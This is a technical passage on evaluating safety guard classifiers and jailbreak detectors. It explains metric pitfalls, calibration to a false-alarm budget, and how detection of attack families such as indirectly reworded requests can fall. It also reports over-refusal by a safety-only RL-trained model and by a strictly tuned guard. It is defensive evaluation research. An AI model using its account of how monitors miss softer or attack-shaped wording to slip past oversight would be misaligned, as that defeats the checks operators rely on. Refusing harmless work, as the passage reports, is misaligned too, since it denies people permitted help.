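Tuning also needs a single target. Li and Liu chose how many harmless examples to generate for InjecGuard by looking at the average of three columns. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a reward, the reward has to be one number. In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small chat model with a reward that measured only safety. The reward was 1 when the team's guard model judged a response safe and 0 otherwise. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, safe responses rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

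The team gives one refusal rate for a test of 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If that rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model answered only about 75 of them. Even if all of those were harmless, it must have refused at least 134 harmless prompts. A second reward was still a single number, but it also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals. With that reward, 86.5% of responses were safe and only 5.3% were refusals.

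### Test sets with only one class

Many test sets contain only harmful inputs or only harmless ones, which limits the measures that can be reported for them. Precision is always 100% on a harmful-only set because every flag is correct, and recall is undefined on a harmless-only set because there are no harmful inputs to catch. Accuracy is the one familiar measure that works on both, and it equals harmful-input accuracy on the first kind of set and harmless-input accuracy on the second. This probably explains tables like Li and Liu's, where every column is an accuracy and the last is the mean of the others.

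Bassani and Sanchez report recall for the 19 of their 40 datasets that contain only harmful inputs, and F1 for the other 21. A guard that flagged everything would therefore get a perfect score on nearly half of the benchmark. They warn that although harmful-only datasets can expose a guard's weaknesses, a good result on them doesn't support broad claims about its quality.

Llama Guard Defensive, a version of Meta's first Llama Guard retrained on a strict policy, illustrates the warning. In Bassani and Sanchez's results, it caught every prompt in three of the harmful-only sets and at least 95% in several others. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words, its F1 was 0.783, compared with 0.819 for the original Llama Guard and 0.826 for Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model. They read this as a possible sign of exaggerated caution.

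The paper prints no overall average. A public leaderboard followed, and IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that IBM's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places, with the best four scoring "86% and 85%". IBM didn't name the measure. The scores are averages of F1, so 86% is neither the share of harmful inputs that the guard catches nor the share of harmless ones that it passes. IBM probably left out the measure's name to keep the result short enough for a press article.

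### A headline average with both sides below it

The mid-2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis also leads with an average, but it shows the two accuracies further down. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which built four of the 15 models tested, and says it carried out the analysis independently. Each model classified 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest.

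Artificial Analysis calculates the headline score as the unweighted mean of the F1 scores on the three datasets, so that ToxicChat, by far the largest, doesn't dominate. A later chart plots recall (harmful-input accuracy) against specificity (harmless-input accuracy), because F1 "does not show where the errors come from". Readers can view the chart for each dataset separately, which is useful because ToxicChat's harmless prompts are mostly ordinary requests, while XSTest's are all hard ones.

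Equal weighting limits ToxicChat's influence less than it seems to. The guard from the previous section that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones on every dataset has an F1 of about 0.92 on both WildGuardTest and XSTest. Its F1 on ToxicChat is only 0.70, which lowers the mean to 0.85.

| Change to the guard | WildGuardTest F1 | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest F1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
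| Flags 6% of harmless prompts instead of 5% | −0.6 points | −3.5 points | −0.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Catches 89% of harmful prompts instead of 90% | −0.6 points | −0.5 points | −0.6 points | −0.5 points |

For a guard like this, an extra point of false alarms lowers the average F1 nearly three times as much as an extra point of misses, and three quarters of the drop from false alarms comes from ToxicChat. Some operators would want that balance, but nobody chose it deliberately, and a reader couldn't guess it from the words "average F1". A guard that flagged everything would score about 0.45 on this average, so 0.45 is the baseline for judging the published bars.

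### Recovering the false-alarm rate

Recall is the same as harmful-input accuracy. Readers can calculate harmless-input accuracy from recall, precision and the proportion of harmful inputs in the test set. Harsh and colleagues' results for Qwen Guard, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, illustrate the calculation.

1. The benchmark has 79,331 items, of which 43,393 (54.7%) are harmful and 35,938 are safe.
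2. Recall is 83.97%, so the guard caught 36,437 harmful items.
3. Precision is 68.79%, so those catches make up 68.79% of its flags. It must have raised 36,437 ÷ 0.6879 = 52,969 flags in all.
4. The other 16,532 flags are false alarms.
5. Dividing by the 35,938 safe items gives a false-alarm rate of 46.0%.

The number of items cancels out, which leaves a formula in recall *R*, precision *P* and prevalence *p*:

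false-alarm rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × *R* × (1/*P* − 1)

For Qwen Guard, this is 1.207 × 0.8397 × 0.4537 = 0.460. Harmless-input accuracy is one minus that, or 54%.

Other pairs of published measures work too. Here *F* is F1, *A* is plain accuracy and *b* is balanced accuracy.

| Published with recall | False-alarm rate | Is prevalence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × *R* × (1/*P* − 1) | yes |
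| F1 | [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (2*R*/*F* − 1 − *R*) | yes |
| Accuracy | 1 − (*A* − *pR*) ÷ (1 − *p*) | yes |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 + *R* − 2*b* | no |

The last row can apply even where a paper doesn't mention balanced accuracy. Harsh and colleagues list ROC-AUC, which normally summarises a classifier's performance at every threshold. It equals balanced accuracy when it is calculated from the classifier's yes-or-no labels, and the figures in their ROC-AUC column match balanced accuracy. Their figure for Qwen Guard is 0.6894, which again gives a false-alarm rate of 46%.

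#### When the formula fails

The figures used in the formula must all come from the same test set at the same threshold, with "harmful" as the positive class. The reader has to apply the formula to each dataset separately, because it doesn't hold for precision and recall averaged over several datasets. It also doesn't hold for precision averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, which some software reports by default.

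Rounding matters when precision is close to 100% and most of the test set is harmful. Suppose a paper reports a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.99 on a set that is 90% harmful. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of 8%, but a precision rounded to 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the true rate between 4% and 12%.

Dropping items can also change the prevalence. Harsh and colleagues excluded outputs that counted as errors. For GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, the false-alarm rate is 21.7% when calculated from precision and 22.5% when calculated from balanced accuracy. The two would agree if about 55.6% of the items it answered were harmful, instead of 54.7%. The 22.5% figure is more reliable because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence.

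Recovering the rate in more than one way also tests whether a paper's figures are consistent. Harsh and colleagues print a confusion matrix for each guard, and only Qwen Guard's agrees with their tables. Nemotron Safety, NVIDIA's guard, flags 31% of safe items in the tables and 39% in its matrix. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard flags 7% in the tables and 21% in its matrix. In all 13 mismatches, the matrix gives the higher rate, by 8 to 16 points. The cause isn't clear. The rates below come from the tables because those for precision, accuracy and results by dataset agree with one another, but anyone choosing among these guards should ask for the raw counts.

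#### When a paper gives only F1

F1 and prevalence alone give a range for each accuracy. At one extreme, the guard raises no false alarms and catches *F* ÷ (2 − *F*) of the harmful inputs. At the other, it catches all of them and has a false-alarm rate of

[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × 2(1 − *F*) ÷ *F*

Llama Guard Defensive's F1 of 0.783 on XSTest could mean that it caught 64% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, or that it caught every harmful prompt and flagged 44% of the harmless ones. Its near-perfect recall on other test sets makes the second more plausible.

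The range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful. The best system in the table by Chrabąszcz and colleagues has an F1 of 96.91 on XSTest. If the test used the usual 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the system must catch at least 94% of the harmful prompts and flag at most 5% of the harmless ones. Its F1 of 76.51 on ToxicChat also means that it flags at most about 5% of harmless prompts, because even a low false-alarm rate lowers F1 substantially when harm is rare. But its harmful-input accuracy there could be anywhere from 62% to 100%.

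Two of the paper's eight columns, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts. F1 on these depends only on recall, and is higher than recall unless recall is 0% or 100%. ShieldGemma's F1 of 69 on HarmBench corresponds to a recall of 53%. The paper reports in an appendix that its system flags about 1% of benign prompts, a rate that an operator couldn't work out from the main table.

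When the range is too wide, the reader has to ask the authors for the four counts for each test set, which are enough to calculate every score discussed so far. It also helps to ask how they turned labels into flags and how many outputs they discarded.

### Fourteen guards ranked by recall

Harsh and colleagues' ranking looks different alongside the recovered false-alarm rates. These are nine of the 14 guards they ranked, with a program that flags everything for comparison.

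| Rank by recall | Guard | Harmful items caught | Safe items flagged (recovered) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | *Flags everything* | *100%* | *100%* | *0.707* | *0.500* |
| 1 | Qwen Guard | 84% | 46% | 0.756 | 0.689 |
| 2 | Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% | 0.761 | 0.730 |
| 3 | WildGuard | 74% | 33% | 0.734 | 0.703 |
| 5 | Granite Guardian | 69% | 25% | 0.726 | 0.718 |
| 7 | DuoGuard | 64% | 24% | 0.693 | 0.698 |
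| 9 | PoliteGuard | 59% | 54% | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| 11 | ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% | 0.586 | 0.668 |
| 12 | Llama Guard 4 | 33% | 11% | 0.468 | 0.612 |
| 13 | GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% | 0.380 | 0.588 |

The program that flags everything would top the ranking and have a higher F1 than eight of the 14 guards. PoliteGuard, a real product that classifies politeness, flags 59% of harmful items and 54% of safe ones. It barely tells them apart, yet it ranks above ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4.

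Qwen Guard ranks seventh on balanced accuracy. It catches about 2,900 more harmful items than Nemotron Safety but raises about 5,300 more false alarms. WildGuard, which ranks third, is less accurate than Nemotron Safety on both harmful and harmless inputs, so operators have no reason to prefer it on this evidence. The ranking by recall can't show that Qwen Guard offers a trade-off against Nemotron Safety while WildGuard does not.

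#### The argument for recall

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content a greater risk than wrongly flagging safe content. They call guards with high precision and low recall dangerous, and argue that catching 25% of harmful content is inadequate however few false alarms a guard raises. That last point is hard to dispute for a guard that works alone. But if a miss is worse than a false alarm, that is a reason to give misses more weight in the score, not to ignore false alarms entirely, as ranking by recall does.

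The argument also depends on which harmful items the guards miss. Their low overall recall comes mostly from not flagging toxic language. Nearly three quarters of the harmful items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets from the web, many of them insulting or profane. The benchmark also includes 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse. Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of the harmful snippets but 93% of the StrongREJECT prompts, and GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 20% and 83%.

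Qwen Guard, the winner, caught only 84 of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts and would rank 11th on that set. Those 70 misses lower its overall recall by less than a fifth of a point. It caught all 103 prompts from HarmBench, a similar set, so something may have gone wrong in the run. An operator who cares most about dangerous requests would still want to know about the misses before choosing this guard for its recall.

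#### Where the safe items come from

Every safe item in the benchmark also comes from RealToxicityPrompts, which Harsh and colleagues list as a limitation that could bias the results. The Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated each item on several dimensions. The researchers used these scores instead of hand labels, and called an item unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. Bassani and Sanchez left RealToxicityPrompts out of GuardBench, partly because its labels are automatic.

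The labels may also depend partly on text that the guards were not given. Each score is an average for the two halves of a snippet, the prompt and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues say that they evaluate only prompts.

The researchers repeated the scoring with other cut-offs, which allows us to recover Qwen Guard's false-alarm rate at each.

| Toxicity score above which an item counts as unsafe | Items labelled safe | Harmful items caught | Safe items flagged (recovered) |
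|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7,479 | 71% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 16,419 | 76% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 35,938 | 84% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 53,932 | 90% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 59,959 | 92% | 58% |

The guard raised the same 53,000 or so flags every time, but changing the labels increased its false-alarm rate from 25% to 58%.

Of the items labelled "safe" at the published cut-off of 0.5, 79% scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which indicates some toxicity. About nine in ten of Qwen Guard's false alarms came from this group. The 46% rate is therefore best read as a result for borderline text, and it is a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests. In the SingProbe tests, Qwen Guard flagged 0.18% of everyday requests, even with "controversial" counted as a flag.

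Harsh and colleagues defend the 0.5 cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results F1 is higher at 0.4 for each of the five leading guards. A peak wouldn't justify the choice anyway, because lowering the cut-off raises the share of inputs labelled harmful, and F1 tends to rise with that share. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.71 at a cut-off of 0.5, 0.88 at 0.4 and 0.95 at 0.3. Their better defence is that Qwen Guard has the highest recall at every cut-off, though recall measures only harmful-input accuracy.

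### What to do with "controversial"

Qwen Guard's first place also depends on how the researchers treated its middle label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines three:

- **Safe:** generally considered safe in most situations.
- **Controversial:** harmful or not depending on context, or a matter on which applications disagree.
- **Unsafe:** generally considered harmful in most situations.

Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training mix made a model more permissive, and used this to create the "controversial" label. They split the training data in half and used different mixes to train a stricter and a more permissive model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the examples they disagreed on became "controversial".

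Harsh and colleagues counted the label as unsafe. They also published the result of the opposite choice.

| "Controversial" counts as | Harmful items caught | Safe items flagged (recovered) | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 7% | 89% | 0.613 | 0.699 | 10th |
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 46% | 69% | 0.756 | 0.689 | 1st |

Both rows describe the same guard. Counting the label as unsafe raises harmful-input accuracy by 37 points and false alarms by 39, so balanced accuracy hardly changes, while the guard's rank by recall rises from tenth to first. Neither balanced accuracy nor recall, published alone, would show that false alarms increased sixfold.

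The researchers argue that a production system must either block or allow each item, so a third label is no use to it, and that catching 37% more harmful content outweighs the extra false alarms. They also cite the 14-point gain in F1, but this is weak support because a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.707 on this benchmark, well above loose mode's 0.613.

The counts behind the two rows show what each label is worth.

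| Qwen Guard's label | Items | Share that the benchmark labels harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | about 22,800 | 89% |
| Controversial | about 30,200 | 53% |
| Safe | about 26,400 | 26% |

The three labels are in the right order, so the middle one, "controversial", carries some information. But items with that label, which make up 38% of the benchmark, are about as likely to be harmful as harmless. The label can still guide an operator, who could send these items to human reviewers or to a slower and better classifier instead of blocking or allowing them immediately.

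#### Averages that take the better mode

The Qwen team explains the two modes by differences between test sets. Some sets reflect a policy of letting borderline prompts through and relying on the main model to answer safely, while others reflect one of blocking risky prompts before they reach the main model. Aegis is one of the stricter sets, and OpenAI's moderation set is one of the more permissive. The F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version fit this explanation.

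| System or mode | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis | Mean of all seven prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode on each set | 82.8 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 87.0 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 and discloses in a note under the table that this figure uses the better mode for each set. Averaging the published scores for each mode separately puts Qwen3Guard just behind PolyGuard in both modes. PolyGuard has only one score for each set. The report's results for classifying English replies are more robust, since the 8B model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, while the best rival averages 79.9.

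The team also trained a 4B version without the middle label. It averaged 85.8 on the seven prompt sets. A version with the label averaged 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set. On these sets, the label raised the average only when the mode was chosen for each set after seeing the results.

An operator can make a similar choice by testing both modes on a labelled sample of their own traffic, but they can make it only once. The 90.0 applies to an operator who could switch policies seven times and guess correctly each time. For a single policy, the relevant row is for the mode that fits that policy.

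*OpenGuardrails (2025)*, which presents a competing product, fairly objects that Qwen3Guard's two fixed modes, as supplied, leave no way to adjust sensitivity gradually. It also objects that Qwen3Guard answers in text, with no score on which to set a threshold, but this is too strong for an open model. An operator who runs Qwen3Guard can read the probabilities it assigns to "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", much as Hu did with four other guards, and set a threshold between the two modes or beyond either.

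## Setting a threshold and reporting detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

An operator who can adjust a guard's threshold needs to know how the guard performs at the setting they will use. AUROC, a common summary metric, doesn't show this because it averages performance across thresholds, including ones no service could use. Evaluators can instead choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, set the threshold to match it, and report the share of harmful inputs the guard catches at that threshold.

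### The ROC curve and the area under it

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows harmful-input accuracy at every false-alarm rate. We can draw one for the ten invented prompts in the first section by starting with the threshold above every score and lowering it past one prompt at a time.

| Score just passed | Prompt newly flagged | False-alarm rate | Harmful-input accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
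| 0.97 | harmful | 0% | 20% |
| 0.88 | harmful | 0% | 40% |
| 0.71 | harmless | 20% | 40% |
| 0.64 | harmful | 20% | 60% |
| 0.52 | harmless | 40% | 60% |
| 0.43 | harmful | 40% | 80% |
| 0.31 | harmless | 60% | 80% |
| 0.22 | harmful | 60% | 100% |
| 0.12 | harmless | 80% | 100% |
| 0.02 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

With the false-alarm rate along the bottom, these points form a staircase, and AUROC is the area under it. Each harmless prompt adds a strip 0.2 wide, as tall as the harmful-input accuracy at that point:

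AUROC = 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) = 0.76

AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The ten prompts make 25 harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 19 of them, which again gives 0.76. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, doesn't change with prevalence, and works for detectors with different score scales. But it weights every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100% equally, so the thresholds that flag at most 1% of harmless inputs can add no more than 0.01 to it.

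Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful inputs at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores 95% of harmful inputs above every harmless one and the other 5% below every harmless one. Detector B scores 5% of harmless inputs above every harmful one and the other 95% below every harmful one. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless inputs, A catches 95% of harmful inputs and B catches none.

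We can work out the least detection that a given AUROC guarantees. Write *α* for the false-alarm rate and *D* for detection at that rate. The curve never falls as it moves right, so its height is at most *D* before *α* and at most 1 after it. The area is then at most *αD* + (1 − *α*), which rearranges to:

*D* ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) ÷ *α*

| AUROC | Guaranteed detection at 5% false alarms | Guaranteed detection at 1% false alarms |
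|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.96 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still catch no harmful inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, though most detectors do better than that.

### Starting from a false-alarm budget

The alternative takes five steps.

1. Choose a false-alarm budget, the largest share of harmless inputs that the guard may flag. The right figure depends on what each error costs in the deployment, and researchers often use 1% or 5%.
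2. Collect harmless calibration inputs, which serve only to set the threshold. They should resemble the traffic that the guard will receive.
3. Score them and sort the scores. With 1,000 inputs and a budget of 1%, put the threshold at the 11th-highest score, so that the guard flags the ten inputs above it.
4. Keep that threshold and measure the false-alarm rate again on separate harmless inputs from real traffic. The rate on the calibration inputs is 1% by construction, so it proves nothing.
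5. Run the guard on harmful inputs at the same threshold. Report the share caught for each kind of harm or attack, next to the false-alarm rate from step 4.

Published evaluations often skip step 4, and a large experiment on jailbreak detectors shows what that can hide.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors with four chat models and twelve families of jailbreak prompts. Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use signals from inside the chat model as it processes a prompt. The fifth, windowed perplexity, is a simple baseline that measures how unusual the text is to a language model.

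The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, which come from real chatbot users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the chat model, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the 5% target.

They also set the thresholds again, using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. These are the results with Llama-2 as the chat model, with detection averaged over the twelve attack families.

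| Detector | ToxicChat false alarms, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

MTK ranks first of the five detectors with the Dolly thresholds, but third with the ToxicChat thresholds, which bring every detector's false-alarm rate to between 4% and 6%. Much of its 96.5% detection rate with the Dolly thresholds came from a threshold so loose that it also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless users.

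With only 200 calibration prompts, some drift from the target false-alarm rate is normal. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could raise a 5% target to about 9%, so it could explain the 7.8% rate for GradSafe and HiddenDetect. Most of the other rates are well above 9%. The small sample isn't the main cause of those, because thresholds for MTK set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold did.

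The more likely cause is that Dolly's tidy instructions score lower than real users' prompts, which puts the threshold too low. MTK and the linear probe also use other Dolly prompts as their harmless examples, so Dolly is an especially easy test for them. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly produced false-alarm rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model. Thresholds set on either real-user collection transferred better to the other, though still imperfectly.

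A poor calibration set can also make a detector too lenient. With Mistral as the chat model and the threshold set on Dolly, HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat, about half the allowed false-alarm rate. At that threshold, it caught 3.7% of attacks, compared with 9.4% when the threshold was set on ToxicChat.

### Detection for each kind of attack

Even with the threshold set on realistic traffic, attack families with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. The three pairs of families below are from MTK's results at the 5% budget, and their names serve only as labels.

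| Chat model | Attack family | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3 | PAP (Llama-2 version) | 0.922 | 40.5% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | JailJudge | 0.918 | 55.0% |

If harmful and harmless scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.942 would catch about 73% of attacks at the false-alarm rate in the first row. MTK caught 11.4% because most SAA prompts scored in a narrow band just below the threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold, detection rose to 100% and false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 to 38 on 500 harmless prompts.

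The original SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores are so close. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them with Llama-2, although it caught 93.5% of the same requests without the text the attack adds.

A detector can have a low detection rate because its threshold is too strict or because it ranks attacks below harmless prompts, and AUROC helps to tell which. MTK ranks most SAA prompts above most harmless ones, so a looser threshold would catch them but also raise more false alarms. HiddenDetect has an AUROC of only 0.09 on SAA with Llama-3, so it scores these attacks below most harmless prompts. Loosening its threshold would flag a large share of harmless prompts before it caught many attacks.

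Changing a detector to catch one family better can also reduce its detection of the others. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful references with SAA-like prompts and reset the threshold. With Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, both fell, SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Developers therefore need to retest every family after a change aimed at one.

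The table may also overstate MTK's performance, because it uses the reference prompts from MTK's public release. Those prompts were drawn at random. When Tehabsim and colleagues compared 50 draws for each chat model, the released draw had the highest average AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth.

### What remains at a 1% budget

A 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt one harmless request in twenty, so the researchers consider 1% closer to what a deployed service needs. These are the averages over the twelve families with Llama-3.

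| Detector | Average AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% | Attacks caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

The linear probe's average of 41.6% is the highest of any internal detector with any of the four chat models. MTK has the highest AUROC in the study, but at a 1% false-alarm rate its detection rate is less than half the probe's.

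The perplexity baseline's AUROC is not far above chance, but its detection rate is almost as high as MTK's. With Llama-2 it is higher, 17.1% against 12.5%, although perplexity's AUROC is 0.574 and MTK's is 0.935. At the 1% false-alarm rate, perplexity detects every SAA prompt but few prompts from most other families. The average detection rate weights each family equally, so SAA alone contributes more than eight percentage points to perplexity's. An operator who already runs MTK might gain more from adding perplexity than from replacing MTK with another high-AUROC detector.

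These figures don't rank the detectors reliably, and the researchers warn against using them that way. They had to adapt HiddenDetect, and also GradSafe for three of the chat models. With Llama-3 and a 1% false-alarm budget, the measured rates ranged from 0.4% to 1.0%, or two to five flags among 500 prompts, so the detectors weren't compared at exactly the same false-alarm rate. The attackers used published prompts without adapting them to the detectors, and real attackers who did adapt them would probably get more through.

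### Why comparisons need matched false-alarm rates

A guard catches more harmful inputs when it flags more inputs overall, even if it picks the extra ones at random. Suppose a guard catches 40% of harmful inputs with a 1% false-alarm rate. If it also flagged a random tenth of the inputs it lets through, it would catch 46% of harmful inputs, but its false-alarm rate would rise to almost 11%. Judged by detection rate alone, the guard would seem to have improved. Comparing guards at the same false-alarm rate removes this advantage, so any remaining difference in detection comes from how well each guard separates harmful inputs from harmless ones.

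In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The test included 344 harmful requests that a chat model, Gemma-4-31B, refuses when the wording is blunt but answers when it is softer. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them in the softer wording.

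Flagging whatever either of two monitors flagged cut the misses to 108 for the best pair, but that pair raised false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold loosened to the same false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. So 37 of the pair's 45 extra catches came from accepting more false alarms, and only eight from the second monitor. When Karne held the pairs to a total false-alarm rate of 1%, no pair that flagged on either monitor's verdict beat the best single monitor.

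#### Comparing with a system that has no threshold

Some systems have only one operating point. For example, a chat model either refuses a request or answers it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared these refusals with monitors in 15 chat models.

They counted how many harmless prompts each chat model refused, then set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly that many. The prompts were existing requests reworded so that the harmful ones looked harmless and the harmless ones looked harmful. The typical chat model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. The results below show how many harmful prompts the monitors caught at the same false-alarm rate, as medians over the 15 models.

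| System | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, reading the model's state at the end of the user's message | 23% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 24% |
| The chat model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, reading the model's state just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard monitors the chat model's internal activations, and its result depends on where it reads them. Just before the reply, the activations largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so the 44% comes partly from measuring refusal more accurately. The researchers had identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. An audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all of which the search had counted as answers, found that only 13 gave harmful help. Part of Latent Guard's apparent gain therefore comes from errors in the refusal labels.

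A matched false-alarm rate also holds only for the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Mishra and colleagues used 536 such prompts: 300 harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording and 236 ordinary instructions containing a few alarming words. When they set the thresholds on the 236 instructions alone, some monitors trained on 2,000 examples of each class beat the refusals by 47 to 57 points. Those monitors had trained on similar harmless prompts, which probably explains much of the advantage. A claim about detection at a matched rate should name both the rate and the harmless set.

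### The effect of wording

Karne's main test divides harmful inputs by how plainly they state their aim. Language models rewrote 647 requests at three levels, from indirect to blunt, and human annotators checked a sample to confirm that the intent had stayed the same. Each guard's threshold was set to give a 1% false-alarm rate on WildChat and stayed fixed.

| Guard | Indirect: AUROC, share caught | Direct: AUROC, share caught | Blunt: AUROC, share caught |
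|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70, 15% | 0.94, 77% | 0.99, 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85, 40% | 0.99, 89% | 1.00, 99% |
| WildGuard | 0.96, 54% | 0.99, 88% | 1.00, 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86, 59% | 0.95, 74% | 0.96, 76% |

On indirect requests, WildGuard has a much higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but catches fewer of them. On blunt requests, gpt-oss-safeguard catches the fewest of the four guards. A single detection rate would depend on the mix of blunt and indirect requests in the test, and benchmarks with mostly blunt requests would favour the other three guards.

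Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. The guards were weakest on the wording that the chat model was most likely to answer. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those that Gemma answered. An input guard adds the most protection on requests that the chat model would answer, so a tester who knows which model the guard will protect should report the guard's results on those requests separately.

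A report should also give the false-alarm rate for each kind of input. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of 450 harmful requests and again set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. Detection of held-out indirect requests that Gemma answers rose from 24% to 98%. The retrained classifier flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 16.1% of the same prompts after an indirect rewrite, because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Including harmless prompts in all three wordings in the training data lowered that rate to 1.1%, with detection at 89%.

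### How developers report it

In self-assessment, Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after replying. Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

The 78% was measured against another classifier, so it is a rate of agreement, not harmful-input accuracy. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, 900 of them truly harmful, and misses another 300 harmful ones (invented figures). If self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000, it could be catching anywhere from 57% to 90% of the 1,200 harmful conversations, depending on how many of the 780 are harmful and how many of the 300 it also flags. Any of the 300 it flags would be counted as false positives,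 because the stronger classifier missed them. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic says self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified.

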